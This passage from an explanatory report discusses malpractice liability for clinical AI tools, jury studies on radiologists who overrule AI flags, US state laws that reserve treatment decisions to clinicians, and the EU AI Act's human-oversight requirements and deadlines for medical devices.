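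This rule divides responsibility sensibly but could distort screen design. It gives clinicians more protection when the screen shows very little, and developers could add pages of minor warnings to try to shift blame to clinicians. Courts would have to distinguish a warning on page four from one beside the approve button. Excluding rushed reviews helps, but a jury would still decide what was reasonably detectable.

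For tools that act before a clinician's review, the draft would treat whoever controls the system as a health care provider who could be sued for malpractice. That includes the developer and anyone able to deploy, configure or disable the system. A patient could recover the full amount from any one of them. This would protect patients if a small company runs out of money, but a hospital that adjusts a vendor's settings might have to pay for the vendor's mistake. Hospitals would probably demand that vendors cover such losses. The draft, which the Office has described as "not set in stone", has no bill number yet.

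Juries may also judge a clinician differently because an AI was involved. Nonalgorithmic describes a study by Bernstein and colleagues in which 652 adults judged a radiologist who had missed a patient's brain bleed. When the case involved no AI, 56.3% sided with the patient. That share rose to 72.9% when an AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist disagreed, but fell to 48.8% when participants learned that half of the AI's flags were false alarms.

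In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who read the scan only once, after the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. They read short written cases and didn't deliberate as a real jury would, so these percentages can't predict verdicts. But the results suggest that overruling an AI carries legal risk, which could push doctors to accept flags they disagree with. A hospital that records the tool's false alarm rate and the doctor's first reading would have better evidence of what the doctor could reasonably have known.

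### State laws that reserve decisions to clinicians

Utah's pilot goes against a trend in other states. Holland & Knight (2026) reports that states have continued to restrict autonomous clinical decisions and to require that patients know about, and sometimes consent to, AI use. Maine's HB 2082, dated April 2026, lets licensed mental health professionals use AI for administration and limited supplementary purposes. They may not use it for treatment decisions or therapeutic communication, or let it interact independently with patients. A 2025 Illinois law also bars AI from making independent therapeutic decisions.

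Other states regulate particular decisions. Under California's SB 1120, only a licensed physician or other qualified health professional may deny care as medically unnecessary, even if the insurer uses AI to process requests. Texas's SB 1188 lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis but requires them to review the records the AI creates.

On Liu and Liu's scale, these laws mostly keep certain tasks at A2 or below. They give patients a named person to hold accountable, but they don't guarantee that the clinician who must decide has time to think. Utah's draft is more permissive about autonomous tools and stricter about what counts as review. A state could combine the two approaches by reserving high-risk decisions to clinicians and setting minimum conditions for making them.

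### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body must assess the device before sale. EU device rules require such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment.

Manufacturers of high-risk systems must design them so that users can interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, the input data and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of patients.

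The Act requires that the people overseeing the system can understand its limits, notice when it behaves unexpectedly, override or ignore its output, and stop it. The system must also help them stay aware of automation bias. A hospital that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

None of this requires a clinician to approve every output of a medical device. An A3 tool could comply if its supervisors could monitor it and intervene, with more oversight where the risk is greater. The Act also doesn't set a minimum time for checking a case. The support requirement gives hospital staff some basis for arguing that 40 seconds is too little, but regulators and courts would have to decide how much support is enough.

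Sheppard's 2025 review, *Healthy AI*, gave August 2026 as the general start date for the Act's high-risk requirements, with some deadlines extending to August 2027. The Act as adopted in 2024 placed medical devices under the 2027 date. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying that date to as late as August 2028, and in December it proposed changing how the Act applies to medical devices. Manufacturers therefore need to check the latest amended text before they plan around the 2027 date.

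Regulators can fine companies that break the Act, but the Act doesn't determine who compensates an injured patient. That depends on national law and on the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which covers software as well as physical products.
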